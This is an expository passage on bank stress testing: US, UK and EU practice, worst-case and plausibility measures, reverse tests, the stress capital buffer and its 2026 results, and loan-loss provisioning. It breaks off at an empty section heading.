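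The Bank of England also varies the severity of its main test with the cycle, but relies more on its policymakers' judgment of how much risk has built up than on a published formula. It used to call this test the annual cyclical scenario, and since 2025 has run it every other year. The Bank also runs exploratory exercises on risks that a standard recession leaves out, but doesn't use them to set capital requirements for individual banks. One in 2017 covered a long period of weak growth and low interest rates, and another in 2021 covered climate change. In the exercise under way in 2026, the Bank is studying how banks and investment funds would behave under stress in private markets, where loans to companies and stakes in them do not trade on an exchange. Because the funds take part too, the Bank can examine how one firm's attempt to protect itself hurts others, which testing each bank in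 isolation would miss.

In the European Union, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, writes the harsh scenario for a test that the European Banking Authority coordinates every other year. The 2025 test covered 64 banks. Its scenario began with worsening geopolitical tensions and trade disputes, and EU output fell by 6.3% over three years. The scenario set a separate path for each country, because a single European average would be of little use for testing a bank that lends mostly in Spain or Finland.

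For 2026 the European Central Bank reversed the procedure by asking 110 banks to find geopolitical events that would reduce their CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points. It calls this a reverse stress test, although a strict one would start from the bank's failure. The approach can uncover dangers that a common scenario misses, because each bank looks for its own. But it depends on banks wanting to find them, and the banker at Haldane's seminar explained why they might not. The capital losses also can't be used to rank the banks, since each bank starts from roughly the same loss.

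### One scenario or several

Tarullo, the former Federal Reserve regulator, has criticised the reliance on a single severe scenario. A bank can be well prepared for one kind of recession and badly exposed to another shock. The Federal Reserve concedes in its policy statement that no single scenario can cover every contingency. It therefore makes the scenario severe enough that banks could also survive other plausible events with losses of a similar size.

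That answer works when a harsher scenario hurts every bank more, but it fails for the bank with $100bn of bonds. A deeper recession with a larger fall in yields would make that bank look safer. To show how much the bank could lose, supervisors would also have to test a rise in interest rates.

The Federal Reserve has tried other scenarios without attaching capital requirements to them. In 2024 it examined what would happen if banks suddenly had to pay much more for their deposits, and what the largest banks would lose if five big hedge funds failed at once. In 2025 it looked at trouble among nonbank lenders, and again at failing hedge funds. Because no bank's dividend depends on the results, these exploratory tests let a supervisor try an unusual idea without a dispute over every assumption, but banks are also free to ignore the findings. Under the revised policy statement, the Board generally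 does not expect to issue additional scenarios and may build particular dangers into the main one instead.

One reason to give every bank the same scenario is that the results can be compared. If two banks face the same recession, a larger fall in one bank's capital reflects its own loans and income, whereas with separate scenarios it might only reflect a harsher test. The Board gave this reason for refusing to design a market shock around each bank's weak points. But it has little force against using several scenarios, as long as every bank faces all of them. The two-shock rule already gives all the trading banks the same two shocks.

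A more practical objection is the extra work. Each added scenario needs a coherent set of paths and another round of projections and checks, and some large banks also have to run the scenarios through their own models. This is a good argument against having dozens of scenarios that affect capital, but a weak one against having two or three.

Banks also want requirements that don't change sharply from year to year. A single scenario provides this only if it stays much the same, and then banks can learn to prepare for that scenario in particular. If the supervisor changes the scenario to follow new dangers, the requirement changes too. A fixed group of contrasting scenarios, with each bank judged on its worst result, could be steadier than a single scenario that alternates between falling and rising interest rates.

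Using several scenarios and counting the worst result would also be stricter. Suppose a bank's CET1 ratio falls by 2.5 percentage points in a recession with falling rates and by 3.5 points in one with rising rates. Counting the worse result raises the bank's required buffer by one point compared with using the first recession alone, and adding a third scenario could raise it further but not lower it. To keep the average requirement the same, a supervisor would have to make each scenario milder, which would leave banks less protected against an ordinary deep recession.

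## In what sense a stress test is a worst-case rule

If counting the worse of two scenarios protects banks better than using one, a supervisor could in principle go further and search every plausible scenario for the one that hurts each bank most. McNeil (2012), in *Multivariate Stress Testing for Solvency*, defines a stress test in this general way:

required capital = the largest value of L(s) over all scenarios s in S

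L(s) is the bank's loss in scenario s, and S is the plausible set, the scenarios the supervisor considers likely enough to guard against. The rule uses the largest loss in S, regardless of how probable that scenario is, so the result depends heavily on which scenarios the supervisor includes. The Federal Reserve's recession test has only one scenario in its set, so there is nothing to compare. Its new rule for trading banks compares two market shocks and counts the worse one.

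### Measuring plausibility

A scenario seems less plausible the further it is from what usually happens. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, turn this intuition into a number called the Mahalanobis distance. It measures each variable's change in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical movement) and allows for the tendency of some variables to move together. For two shocks x and y with correlation c, the distance from the average scenario is

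distance = √[(x² − 2cxy + y²) / (1 − c²)]

Suppose x is a rise in unemployment, y is a fall in house prices, and their correlation is 0.5. If both get worse by two standard deviations, the distance is 2.3. If unemployment and house prices both rise by two standard deviations, the distance is 4, because unemployment and house prices usually move in opposite directions. The plausible set contains every scenario within some maximum distance.

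The same measure helps to complete a scenario when the supervisor has chosen only part of it. If unemployment rises by three standard deviations, the most plausible fall in house prices is 1.5 standard deviations, which is the average fall given that rise in unemployment. The whole scenario then has a distance of 3, compared with 3.5 if house prices stay unchanged. Breuer and colleagues show that filling in the average values given the chosen part produces the most plausible scenario for a broad family of distributions that includes the bell curve. The Federal Reserve does something similar when it works out GDP and inflation from its unemployment path.

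Earlier researchers had fixed the probability of the plausible set instead of its distance, for example by choosing a set that contains 95% of outcomes. Such a set expands as the analyst adds variables, a problem that a fixed distance avoids. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who study the same foreign bonds. The first uses 150 variables, and the second, who divides interest rates more finely by maturity, uses 310. Both use a 95% set, but the second calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as large.

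### Two banks and one scenario

Now let x be a fall in house prices and y a rise in interest rates, both measured in standard deviations. If the two are independent, the distance is √(x² + y²), and a limit of 3 makes the plausible set a circle of radius 3.

Bank A is mainly a mortgage lender and loses 2x + y, in billions of dollars. Its largest loss is $6.7bn, at about (2.7, 1.3) on the edge of the circle, where the shocks are in the same two-to-one proportion as its exposures. Bank B holds mostly long-term bonds and loses x + 2y. It loses $5.4bn in Bank A's worst scenario and $6.7bn in its own. Bank C loses x − 2y, so it benefits when interest rates rise.

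| Scenario (x, y) | Bank A's loss | Bank B's loss | Bank C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.7, 1.3), worst for A | $6.7bn | $5.4bn | 0 |
| (1.3, 2.7), worst for B | $5.4bn | $6.7bn | −$4.0bn (a gain) |
| (2.1, 2.1), a compromise | $6.4bn | $6.4bn | −$2.1bn (a gain) |
| (1.3, −2.7), worst for C | 0 | −$4.0bn (a gain) | $6.7bn |

One common scenario is therefore not the worst case for every bank. How much this matters depends on how different the banks are. The compromise scenario gives Banks A and B about 95% of their worst losses, which may be good enough, but it makes Bank C look safe. In *Systematic Scenario Selection*, Flood and Korenko propose spreading a limited number of scenarios across the range of possibilities to reduce the chance of missing a weakness like Bank C's.

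A supervisor might instead stress each variable separately and add up the losses. A shock of x = 3 costs Bank A $6bn and a shock of y = 3 costs it $3bn, for a total of $9bn. But the scenario with both shocks is at a distance of 4.2, well outside the circle, so adding the losses overstates the loss here. McNeil warns that adding can also understate the loss when the shocks make each other worse.

### A search that found a hidden danger

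Breuer and colleagues tried their search on a model portfolio of €1m in loans to 100 borrowers, either in euros or in Swiss francs. They compared a hand-picked scenario, a 3% fall in GDP, with the most harmful scenario at the same distance, which was 5.42. For borrowers with a 2% chance of default, the bank's expected profits were:

| Scenario | Loans in euros | Loans in Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
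| Average | €16,000 | €16,001 |
| GDP falls by 3% | €14,249 | €15,950 |
| Worst at the same distance | €13,291 | −€98,101 |

The recession was a fair test of the euro loans but missed almost all the danger in the franc loans. When the franc rises sharply, borrowers owe more in euros and more of them default. The resulting loss is almost 10% of the amount lent, more than the 8% capital requirement the model assumes. In the search limited to distance 4, the separate moves in exchange rates, interest rates and GDP accounted for about 66% of the loss, and the rest came from the interaction between them.

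The distances themselves may be unreliable. Under a bell curve, a fall of 5.42 standard deviations should happen about once in 30 million years. But the euro area's GDP fell by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper came out. A supervisor who trusted the model and set the limit at 3 would have excluded a recession that was already under way.

### Why worst-case and expected-value rules overlap

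Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked what properties a sensible measure of required capital should have. They proposed four:

- A portfolio that never loses more than another should not need more capital.
- Adding a certain loss of $1bn should raise the requirement by $1bn.
- Two portfolios together should not need more capital than the sum of their separate requirements.
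- Doubling a portfolio should double its requirement.

They called a measure with all four properties coherent. Value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability, can fail the third. Suppose each of two loans has a 0.8% chance of default and the bank must cover losses with 99% confidence. Neither loan needs capital alone, because its chance of default is below 1%. But if defaults are independent, the chance that at least one loan defaults is about 1.6%, so the two together do need capital. Basel II's 99.9% target is a value-at-risk standard, although its formula has extra assumptions that prevent this problem.

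The central result is that, under some technical conditions, every coherent measure has the form

required capital = the largest value of E_Q[L] over all distributions Q in a chosen set

A distribution Q assigns a probability to every scenario, and E_Q[L] is the expected loss under those probabilities. If the set contains only one distribution, the requirement is the ordinary expected loss. In a stress test, each distribution in the set puts all its probability on a single scenario. Another coherent measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. For that 1%, the set consists of one main distribution and every other distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the main one does.

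Worst-case and expected-value rules are therefore more alike than they seem, because both calculate an expected loss. They differ in how many sets of probabilities the decision-maker takes seriously. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe a more flexible version that subtracts a penalty from the expected loss under less credible distributions, so that an unlikely possibility can count a little instead of fully or not at all. They also doubt the fourth property, since it implies that an acceptable position would stay acceptable no matter how much a bank multiplied it.

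### Maxmin expected utility

The same structure appears in the theory of individual choice. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn, and many prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can justify this preference, because red and black would both need to have less than a 50% chance in the second urn.

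Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider several probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility, where utility measures how much someone values an outcome. If the share of black balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected payoff of $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if following this rule. One condition is that mixing two equally good bets never makes the person worse off, which allows for the value of hedging.

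The rule can be applied to the earlier choice between bold loans, which earn $2bn in an ordinary year and lose $10bn in a severe recession, and cautious loans, which earn $1bn or lose $3bn:

| Possible chance of severe recession | Bold: lowest expected value | Cautious: lowest expected value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% only | $1.4bn | $0.8bn | Bold |
| 2–10% | $0.8bn | $0.6bn | Bold |
| 2–20% | −$0.4bn | $0.2bn | Cautious |
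| 0–100% | −$10bn | −$3bn | Cautious |

The first row is the ordinary expected-value rule and the last is maximin. The theorem does not show which range is reasonable. Two supervisors could both accept the rule and still disagree about the loans because one thinks a 20% chance of recession is credible and the other doesn't.

### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the scenarios that would cause it. During the financial crisis the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank supervisor, proposed requiring firms to look for the scenarios most likely to make their business unviable. In McNeil's formal version, the bank finds the most plausible scenario that would use up its capital.

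Suppose Bank A has $8bn of capital. The nearest scenario that would wipe it out is (3.2, 1.6), at a distance of 3.6. With $6.7bn of capital the distance would be 3, so in this simple example the reverse test is the ordinary test run backwards. But in the reverse test the supervisor does not have to choose a limit in advance, and can decide after seeing the distance whether it is too short.

Supervisors can also use the distance to compare banks that face different dangers. If Bank B also has $8bn of capital, its nearest failure is at the same distance, 3.6, although the main cause would be interest rates. The European Central Bank could in principle rank the banks in its 2026 exercise by how plausible their geopolitical events were, if the banks searched honestly and measured plausibility the same way.

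The most plausible failure scenario may be only slightly more plausible than several others, so *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* also collects the failure scenarios close to it. *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, by Glasserman, Kang and Kang, estimates the most likely causes of large losses from data, without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

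### Choosing scenarios to learn about banks

So far we have assumed that the supervisor knows exactly how each bank's losses depend on the shocks. In reality, supervisors run stress tests partly to find this out. *Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2025) studies a supervisor who doesn't know the banks' exposures, asks them to report their losses in hypothetical scenarios, and then decides what to do.

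The two-shock example shows why it is useful to test a scenario that isn't Bank A's worst case. Suppose a bank reports a loss of $6.7bn at (2.7, 1.3). It could be Bank A, or it could be a bank that loses nothing when house prices fall but loses 5y when interest rates rise, and so would lose $15bn in its own worst scenario. If the supervisor also asks about (0, 3), where only interest rates rise, Bank A reports $3bn and the other bank reports $15bn.

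Real loss estimates contain errors, so Parlatore and Philippon assume that the supervisor combines them with a Kalman filter, a method that gives more weight to more precise information. The best scenarios depend on what the supervisor already knows and how it can use the results. It can set capital requirements, which should cover the losses in an adverse scenario, and it can order banks to reduce particular exposures. In the 2022 working-paper version, the best use of such orders depends on how the remaining uncertainty about exposures relates to the risks. This supports running exploratory tests alongside the main one, because the scenario that is most informative about a bank need not be the right one for setting its capital.

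### Does probability come back in at the boundary?

Someone has to decide which scenarios belong in a stress test's plausible set. McNeil acknowledges that this choice involves probability, even though one attraction of stress tests is that they seem to avoid estimating probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance relies on averages, standard deviations and correlations, which analysts estimate from past data.

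If the two shocks follow bell curves, the distance limit corresponds to an exact probability. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) gives the conversion, which implies that 98.9% of outcomes are within a distance of 3. Bank A's loss exceeds $6.7bn in only 0.13% of outcomes, because most scenarios outside the circle cause it a smaller loss. The worst-case method therefore sets the same requirement for Bank A as a value-at-risk standard of 99.87%, which is close to Basel II's 99.9% target.

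The result can also be very sensitive to the limit. For Swiss-franc loans to safer borrowers, Breuer and colleagues found that the worst expected result was a profit of €13,859 within a distance of 4, but a loss of €135,203 within a distance of 6. The wider limit also changed the worst scenario from a weaker franc, which made the borrowers' interest payments worth less in euros, to a much stronger franc, which made many of them default.

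The objection is therefore right about the formal method, but it is weaker against a supervisor who bases the scenario on past recessions, as the Federal Reserve does. That supervisor still has to judge what is likely, but doesn't need to know whether the yearly chance of another recession like that of 2007–2009 is 1% or 4%. The drawback of this simpler approach is that its boundary is arbitrary, since a scenario just inside it counts fully while one just outside is ignored.

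### Survival is not maximin

If maximin were applied with no limit on the scenarios, ordinary banking would be impossible. A bank that had to survive the loss of its whole loan book, the case the Basel Committee dismissed as too unlikely, could not lend out any of its depositors' money.

Limiting the scenarios solves this problem, but the capital requirement then doesn't reflect how bad failure would be in a scenario beyond the limit. Suppose two banks each lose $7bn in the test recession. In a slightly deeper recession, the first loses $8bn, while the second, which has sold insurance against company defaults, loses $40bn. The test requires the same capital from both. Föllmer and Weber make the same criticism of value at risk, which can hide very large losses beyond its threshold. Expected shortfall would include those losses, but to calculate it the supervisor would need probabilities for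 the events with the least data. It would be simpler to test the deeper recession as well and use the result to limit the second bank's insurance business, even if requiring capital for the whole $40bn would be too costly.

A stress test also differs from maximin because it lets a bank pursue profit as long as the bank would survive a chosen severe case. Suppose the bank choosing between bold and cautious loans has $12bn of capital, $100bn of risk-weighted assets and a hurdle of 4.5%. The severe recession would leave it with a capital ratio of 2% if it made the bold loans and 9% if it made the cautious ones, so only the cautious loans pass. With $15bn of capital, the bold loans would leave it with 5% and would pass too. The bank could then choose them for their higher expected profit, while maximin would still require the cautious ones.

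## From scenario to losses to a capital requirement

The examples so far took a bank's loss in each scenario as given. The Federal Reserve has to estimate that loss for every bank it tests, using its own models. Banks report detailed data on their loans, securities, income and expenses. The models combine these data with the scenario's paths for unemployment, house prices and other variables to project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. In the 2026 test, those quarters ran from January 2026 to March 2028.

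### Loan losses

The Federal Reserve has more than a dozen loan models, because a credit card balance and an office mortgage go bad for different reasons. The Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models* gives the formula for most types of loan:

loss in a quarter = PD × LGD × EAD

PD and LGD mean much the same as in the Basel II formula, except that PD is the probability that a borrower defaults in a particular quarter of the scenario. EAD, or exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default.

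Suppose a company has drawn $60m of a $100m credit line. In an ordinary quarter it has a 0.25% chance of defaulting, and the bank would lose 30% of the $60m if it did, so the projected loss is $45,000. In a bad quarter of the scenario, the chance of default might be 1.5%, and the bank might lose 40% of a balance that has grown to $80m, because companies in trouble tend to draw more of their credit. The projected loss is now $480,000. It has risen more than tenfold, while the chance of default has risen sixfold, because the balance and the share of it lost have also increased.

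The result is the average loss for borrowers of this kind in the scenario, so the projected loss is closer to an average than to a worst case, even though the scenario itself is extreme. The Federal Reserve leans towards caution where it is unsure. Under its modelling policy, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, staff choosing among several reasonable assumptions should pick one that gives larger losses or lower revenue. If they lack data on a portfolio's risk, they should apply a high loss rate.

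The loss rates for 2026 look very different from those of 2009:

| Projected loss rate | 2009 test, two years | 2026 test, nine quarters |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| Credit cards | 22.5% | 17.1% |
| Commercial property loans | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Commercial and industrial loans | 6.1% | 9.0% |
| All loans | 9.1% | 6.9% |

House prices fall by about 27% in the 2009 scenario and by 30% in the 2026 scenario, but the projected loss rate on first mortgages in 2026 is only a sixth of the 2009 rate, most likely because the mortgages are safer. Lenders became stricter after the crisis, and years of rising house prices have left most borrowers owing far less than their homes are worth.

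### Income and other losses

A bank keeps earning money in a recession, and the income can absorb much of its losses. The Federal Reserve projects 23 items of income and expense separately, three of them by direct calculation. For example, it calculates interest on very short-term lending to other financial firms as the amount lent times the three-month Treasury rate. A bank with $20bn of such loans would earn $740m a year at the 3.7% rate that preceded the 2026 scenario, but only $20m at the scenario's low of 0.1%.

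For another 18 items, the Federal Reserve uses regressions, which are statistical estimates of how each item has moved with the economy and with the bank's own past results. The model sets the last two items, which cover miscellaneous income and expenses, at the bank's median over the previous eight quarters, so the recession does not affect them.

This reliance on past results can make the test milder after good years. Tarullo mentions a similar problem with loss models, which tend to "resist" a hypothetical recession when the economy is growing solidly. Both effects work against the rule that makes the unemployment shock larger in good times.

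Besides losses from the global market shock, the models project operational losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. In 2026 these projected losses came to $211bn, slightly more than those on credit cards. The Federal Reserve averages the estimates from two methods. One relates the whole industry's losses to the economy and divides them among banks by size. The other simulates many combinations of events and takes the loss at a percentile related to how often severe recessions occur. This second method is a probability standard much like value at risk, although the rest of the test relies on a specified scenario.

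### Why the bank may not shrink

The test assumes that the bank's balance sheet stays about the same size throughout the recession. Suppose the example bank, which has $12bn of capital and $100bn of risk-weighted assets, loses $3bn after counting its income. Its ratio falls to 9%. If the bank could also assume that it would cut its risk-weighted assets to $75bn, the ratio would stay at 12% despite the loss, but its customers would lose a quarter of their credit during the recession.

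For a few years after 2009, the Federal Reserve let banks plan for their balance sheets to shrink somewhat, but in 2014 it began to assume slight growth instead. Tarullo explains that the aim was to ensure that any fall in lending during a recession would come from weak demand for loans, not a shortage of capital. Assuming growth also makes the test stricter. If the example bank's risk-weighted assets grew by 2%, its ratio would fall to 8.8%. In 2020 the Federal Reserve returned to assuming a constant balance sheet.

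### Supervisors' models or banks' models

In 2009 the banks made the first estimates and supervisors corrected them. The European test still works roughly this way. Banks run the common scenario through their own models under common rules, such as a constant balance sheet, and supervisors then challenge the results.

A bank knows its own borrowers better than the supervisor does, and a model built for the whole industry can miss what is unusual about them. But the bank also gains from a low estimate of its losses. Two banks with identical loans could report different losses, and the supervisor would have to work out whether better information or optimism explained the difference. Common rules limit optimism, but each one also replaces some of the bank's knowledge with the supervisor's assumptions.

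When the supervisor runs the models, identical loans produce identical estimated losses, so the results are easier to compare. Tarullo says a main advantage of the American test is that it avoids the unreliability of banks' own models. But any mistake in the supervisor's model applies to every bank. If the model understates losses on commercial property, all the banks look safer than they are, and all have a reason to make more of those loans. Tarullo also criticises the Federal Reserve's model for leaving out both second-round effects, such as one bank's troubles spreading to others, and market evidence that a bank's assets are worth less than its accounts show.

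Supervisor-run models seem better for setting capital requirements that differ from bank to bank, because banks have the strongest incentive to understate losses when their own estimates directly set the requirement. Banks' estimates would still be useful as a check.

### The stress capital buffer

The projections give a path for each bank's CET1 ratio, and the lowest point on that path determines how much capital the bank needs. The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, its 2025 proposal to change the calculation, describes the existing formula:

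stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + D)

D is four quarters of planned dividends on common shares, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The bank's full requirement is

required CET1 ratio = 4.5% + stress capital buffer + any surcharge

The surcharge applies only to the eight US banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system.

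Suppose the example bank has $8bn of losses and $5bn of income in the scenario. Ignoring tax, its capital falls by $3bn, from $12bn to $9bn, and its ratio falls from 12% to 9%. It plans to pay $0.5bn of dividends over the next year, or 0.5% of risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is therefore 3 + 0.5 = 3.5%, and its required ratio is 4.5 + 3.5 = 8%. The bank has 12%, so it is $4bn above the requirement.

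The bank would have to start with at least 8% to meet the 4.5% minimum after the recession. If it began with $8bn of capital, lost $3bn and paid the $0.5bn dividend, it would have exactly $4.5bn left.

A bank that falls below its required ratio can keep operating, but it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. These limits tighten as its ratio falls further into the buffer. The bank may use up the buffer in a real recession, but the limits still apply.

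Having more capital does not reduce the buffer. If the example bank had $15bn of capital, the same recession would take its ratio from 15% to 12%, and its buffer would still be 3.5%. To lower the requirement, the bank has to hold safer assets, earn more under stress or plan smaller dividends. It can cut its planned dividends even after seeing its preliminary result, and cancelling the $0.5bn dividend would reduce its buffer to 3%.

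### Payout reviews from 2011 to 2020

The buffer dates only from 2020. Before that, the Federal Reserve used the test to decide whether a bank could carry out its plans for dividends and share buybacks. Each large bank submitted a capital plan every year, and the Federal Reserve could object to it for two reasons.

The first was numerical. The bank had to stay above every minimum ratio in the severe scenario even if it made all its planned payouts over the following two years. Suppose the example bank planned to pay $0.5bn of dividends and buy back $2bn of shares each year. The recession would reduce its capital from $12bn to $9bn, and the payouts would reduce it further to $4bn. The bank would then be below the 4.5% hurdle, so the Federal Reserve would object and the bank would have to cut its planned payouts by at least $0.5bn.

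The other reason was poor planning. Tarullo recalls that during the 2009 test, many of the largest banks needed days to work out how much a single important counterparty owed them across all their departments. A bank that cannot measure its exposures might pass the supervisor's scenario and still be badly hurt by a different one, so the review of planning was partly a remedy for having only one severe scenario.

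These tests no longer had the Treasury's 2009 promise of capital behind them. According to Tarullo, some Federal Reserve staff opposed publishing results for individual banks because investors and depositors might pull back from a bank that fell short. Others argued that runs were unlikely, since a bank could always fix a shortfall by paying less to shareholders. Tarullo says the second group was right, although the shares of banks that failed the test sometimes fell. A public test can therefore work without a backstop when banks are profitable and can fix a shortfall by keeping more of their profits, which the weakest banks could not do in early 2009.

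The Federal Reserve estimates that common equity at the tested banks rose from 4.9% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.3% at the end of 2018. Tarullo credits the reviews with part of this increase.

By then, however, the reviews conflicted with the ordinary capital rules. Those rules had gained a fixed 2.5% buffer, and a bank whose capital fell into it had to restrict payouts, yet the reviews assumed the bank would continue them in full. The ordinary rules also included surcharges for the biggest banks, which the reviews left out. In 2020 the Federal Reserve combined the two systems by replacing the fixed buffer with the stress capital buffer. It had already begun to phase out objections based on poor planning.

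The change also relaxed the test. The new formula counts one year of dividends and no buybacks, and banks no longer have to meet a separate leverage minimum after the simulated recession. Tarullo, who had announced the outline of the reform in 2016, calls the final version considerably more favourable to banks. Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor who had supported the idea early on, voted against it. Adding the surcharges offset some of the loosening for the biggest banks, but regional banks have no surcharge, and their total requirements fell.

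The old assumption about payouts was unrealistic under the new rules, but it had a basis in experience. Many large banks kept paying dividends during the 2007–2009 crisis while losing money and receiving emergency public capital.

### The 2026 results

The 2026 test covered 32 banks. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* projects total losses of $708bn, including $625bn on loans. The banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2%, and every bank stays above the 4.5% minimum.

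The banks would also earn $719bn before these losses, after deducting operational losses. Over the nine quarters they would roughly break even before tax, and their combined ratio would end at 12.7%, almost where it began. The ratio falls temporarily because of the timing of the losses. It drops to 11.5% in the first quarter, when banks take the market shock and start setting money aside for future loan losses, and reaches its low in the fourth quarter. The buffer formula uses the lowest point because a bank has to survive the middle of a recession to benefit from the recovery.

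The range across banks is wide:

| Bank | Starting ratio | Lowest ratio | Fall, in points | Loan-loss rate | Income before losses, % of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB USA | 22.6% | 14.4% | 8.2 | 4.2% | −0.4% |
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Capital One | 14.3% | 11.0% | 3.3 | 17.1% | 9.7% |
| Bank of America | 11.4% | 9.9% | 1.4 | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Synchrony | 12.6% | 12.5% | 0.1 | 20.7% | 21.4% |
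| Charles Schwab | 30.4% | 32.2% | −1.9 (a rise) | 0.7% | 3.5% |

(Some falls differ slightly from the difference between the ratios because of rounding.)

Synchrony, which lends mainly through credit cards, has the highest loan-loss rate of the 32 banks, but its capital ratio barely falls because card lending earns so much interest. DB USA, part of Deutsche Bank, has a low loan-loss rate but the largest fall in its ratio, because it has no income to absorb its losses. It still ends up with one of the highest ratios in the test because it started with so much capital. The results for card lenders depend heavily on the income model. If Synchrony's projected income were a fifth lower, the bank would have about $5bn less to absorb losses over the nine quarters.

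The combined fall of 1.6 percentage points is the smallest since the buffer began in 2020. The fall was 2.8 points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025, although the group of banks changes from year to year. According to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*, higher loan losses and smaller gains on bonds each made the fall 0.2 points larger than in 2025, while higher net interest income made it 0.5 points smaller.

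### The freeze until 2027

The 2026 results did not change any bank's capital requirement. In February 2026 the Board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, said in the announcement (Federal Reserve, 2026) that waiting would allow the Board to correct any deficiencies in the models first. Barr (2026) dissented, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the freeze left buffers at outdated levels.

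The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the frozen buffers, which range from 2.5% to 11.5%. Eight are based on the 2024 test, because smaller banks in the group usually take the test every other year. First Citizens has a buffer of 2.5%, the default for a bank without an earlier result. Its capital ratio fell by 4.4 points in the 2026 test, so the usual formula would have set its buffer at least 1.9 points higher.

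First Citizens is the only bank whose capital ratio fell by more than its frozen buffer in the 2026 test. Adding dividends might put a few others slightly over. For many banks, the freeze probably kept the requirement higher than the 2026 test would have set it. For example, Citizens (a different bank) has a frozen buffer of 4.5%, but its ratio fell by only 2 points. Barr is right that the buffers are out of date, but they are not generally too low by the test's own measure.

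For 14 of the 33 banks on the list, the test makes no difference to the requirement. They have the minimum buffer of 2.5%, which they would need under the ordinary rules anyway. One of them is JPMorgan Chase, whose required ratio of 11.5% includes a surcharge of 4.5%. A somewhat harsher scenario might not raise the requirement for these banks.

### Averaging two years of results

From 2028 the Federal Reserve will calculate the buffer from the average fall in capital across a bank's two most recent annual tests. The 2027 test will be the first to use models revised after public comment, so 2028 will be the first year with two such results. The Federal Reserve expects the September 2026 rules to reduce the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50% without materially changing their overall level, as Haberler (2026), a Turkish news site, reported in *Fed, stres testi kurallarını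 nihai hale getirdi*.

Suppose the example bank's ratio falls by 3 points in two successive tests and then by 5 points in the next two. With dividends of 0.5%, its buffer would jump from 3.5% to 5.5% under the old method. With averaging, it would rise to 4.5% in the first year and 5.5% in the second.

An expected reduction of about half makes sense if results are unrelated from year to year. Each year the newest result replaces the one from two years before, so the average changes by half the difference between them. Averaging smooths results less when they follow a trend. Averaging the combined falls from 2020 to 2026 would have reduced the average yearly change from 0.40 to 0.27 points, or by about a third. Individual banks' results are probably more erratic, so the effect on them could be larger.

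Averaging makes the buffer respond more slowly when risk really does rise. The example bank would spend a year with a buffer one percentage point, or $1bn, below what its latest test implied. *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026) makes this objection but acknowledges that averaging is slightly stricter when the falls are shrinking, as they have been recently. Averaging is easiest to justify for changes caused by the test itself, such as a market shock that reverses direction from one year to the next. The latest result is a better guide for a bank that has taken on much riskier loans, and the Federal Reserve can recalculate a buffer early if a bank's risks change materially.

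## How stress capital differs from provisioning for expected losses

The stress capital buffer prepares a bank for a recession that may never come. Some borrowers default even in good years, so banks must also keep a loan-loss allowance for the losses they expect. Accountants subtract this allowance from the value of the loans, so a bank that expects to lose $1.85bn on $100bn of loans reports them as worth $98.15bn. Additions to the allowance, called provisions, are an expense, so they reduce profit and capital. When the bank later writes off a bad loan, the loss comes out of the allowance, and capital does not fall a second time.

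### An expected loss of $1.85bn and a severe loss of $8bn

Suppose the example bank, with $100bn of loans and $12bn of capital, considers three possible futures:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recession | 70% | $1bn | $0.70bn |
| Moderate recession | 25% | $3bn | $0.75bn |
| Severe recession | 5% | $8bn | $0.40bn |
| Expected loss | | | $1.85bn |

The bank would set its allowance at $1.85bn. That would be too small 30% of the time, since losses in either recession would exceed it. The stress test measures whether the bank could survive the $8bn loss, most of which would have to come out of income and capital.

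Changing the probability of the severe recession affects only the expected loss. If the extra probability comes from the no-recession case, the numbers are:

| Probability of severe recession | Expected loss | Loss in the stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.57bn | $8bn |
| 5% | $1.85bn | $8bn |
| 20% | $2.90bn | $8bn |
| 50% | $5.00bn | $8bn |

By contrast, increasing the size of the severe loss affects the stress test much more than the expected loss. If a severe recession with a 5% probability would cost the bank $12bn instead of $8bn, the expected loss rises by $0.2bn, to $2.05bn, while the loss in the stress test rises by $4bn. A bank could therefore take on a large exposure to a rare disaster and hardly change its allowance.

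### The incurred-loss method and its failure

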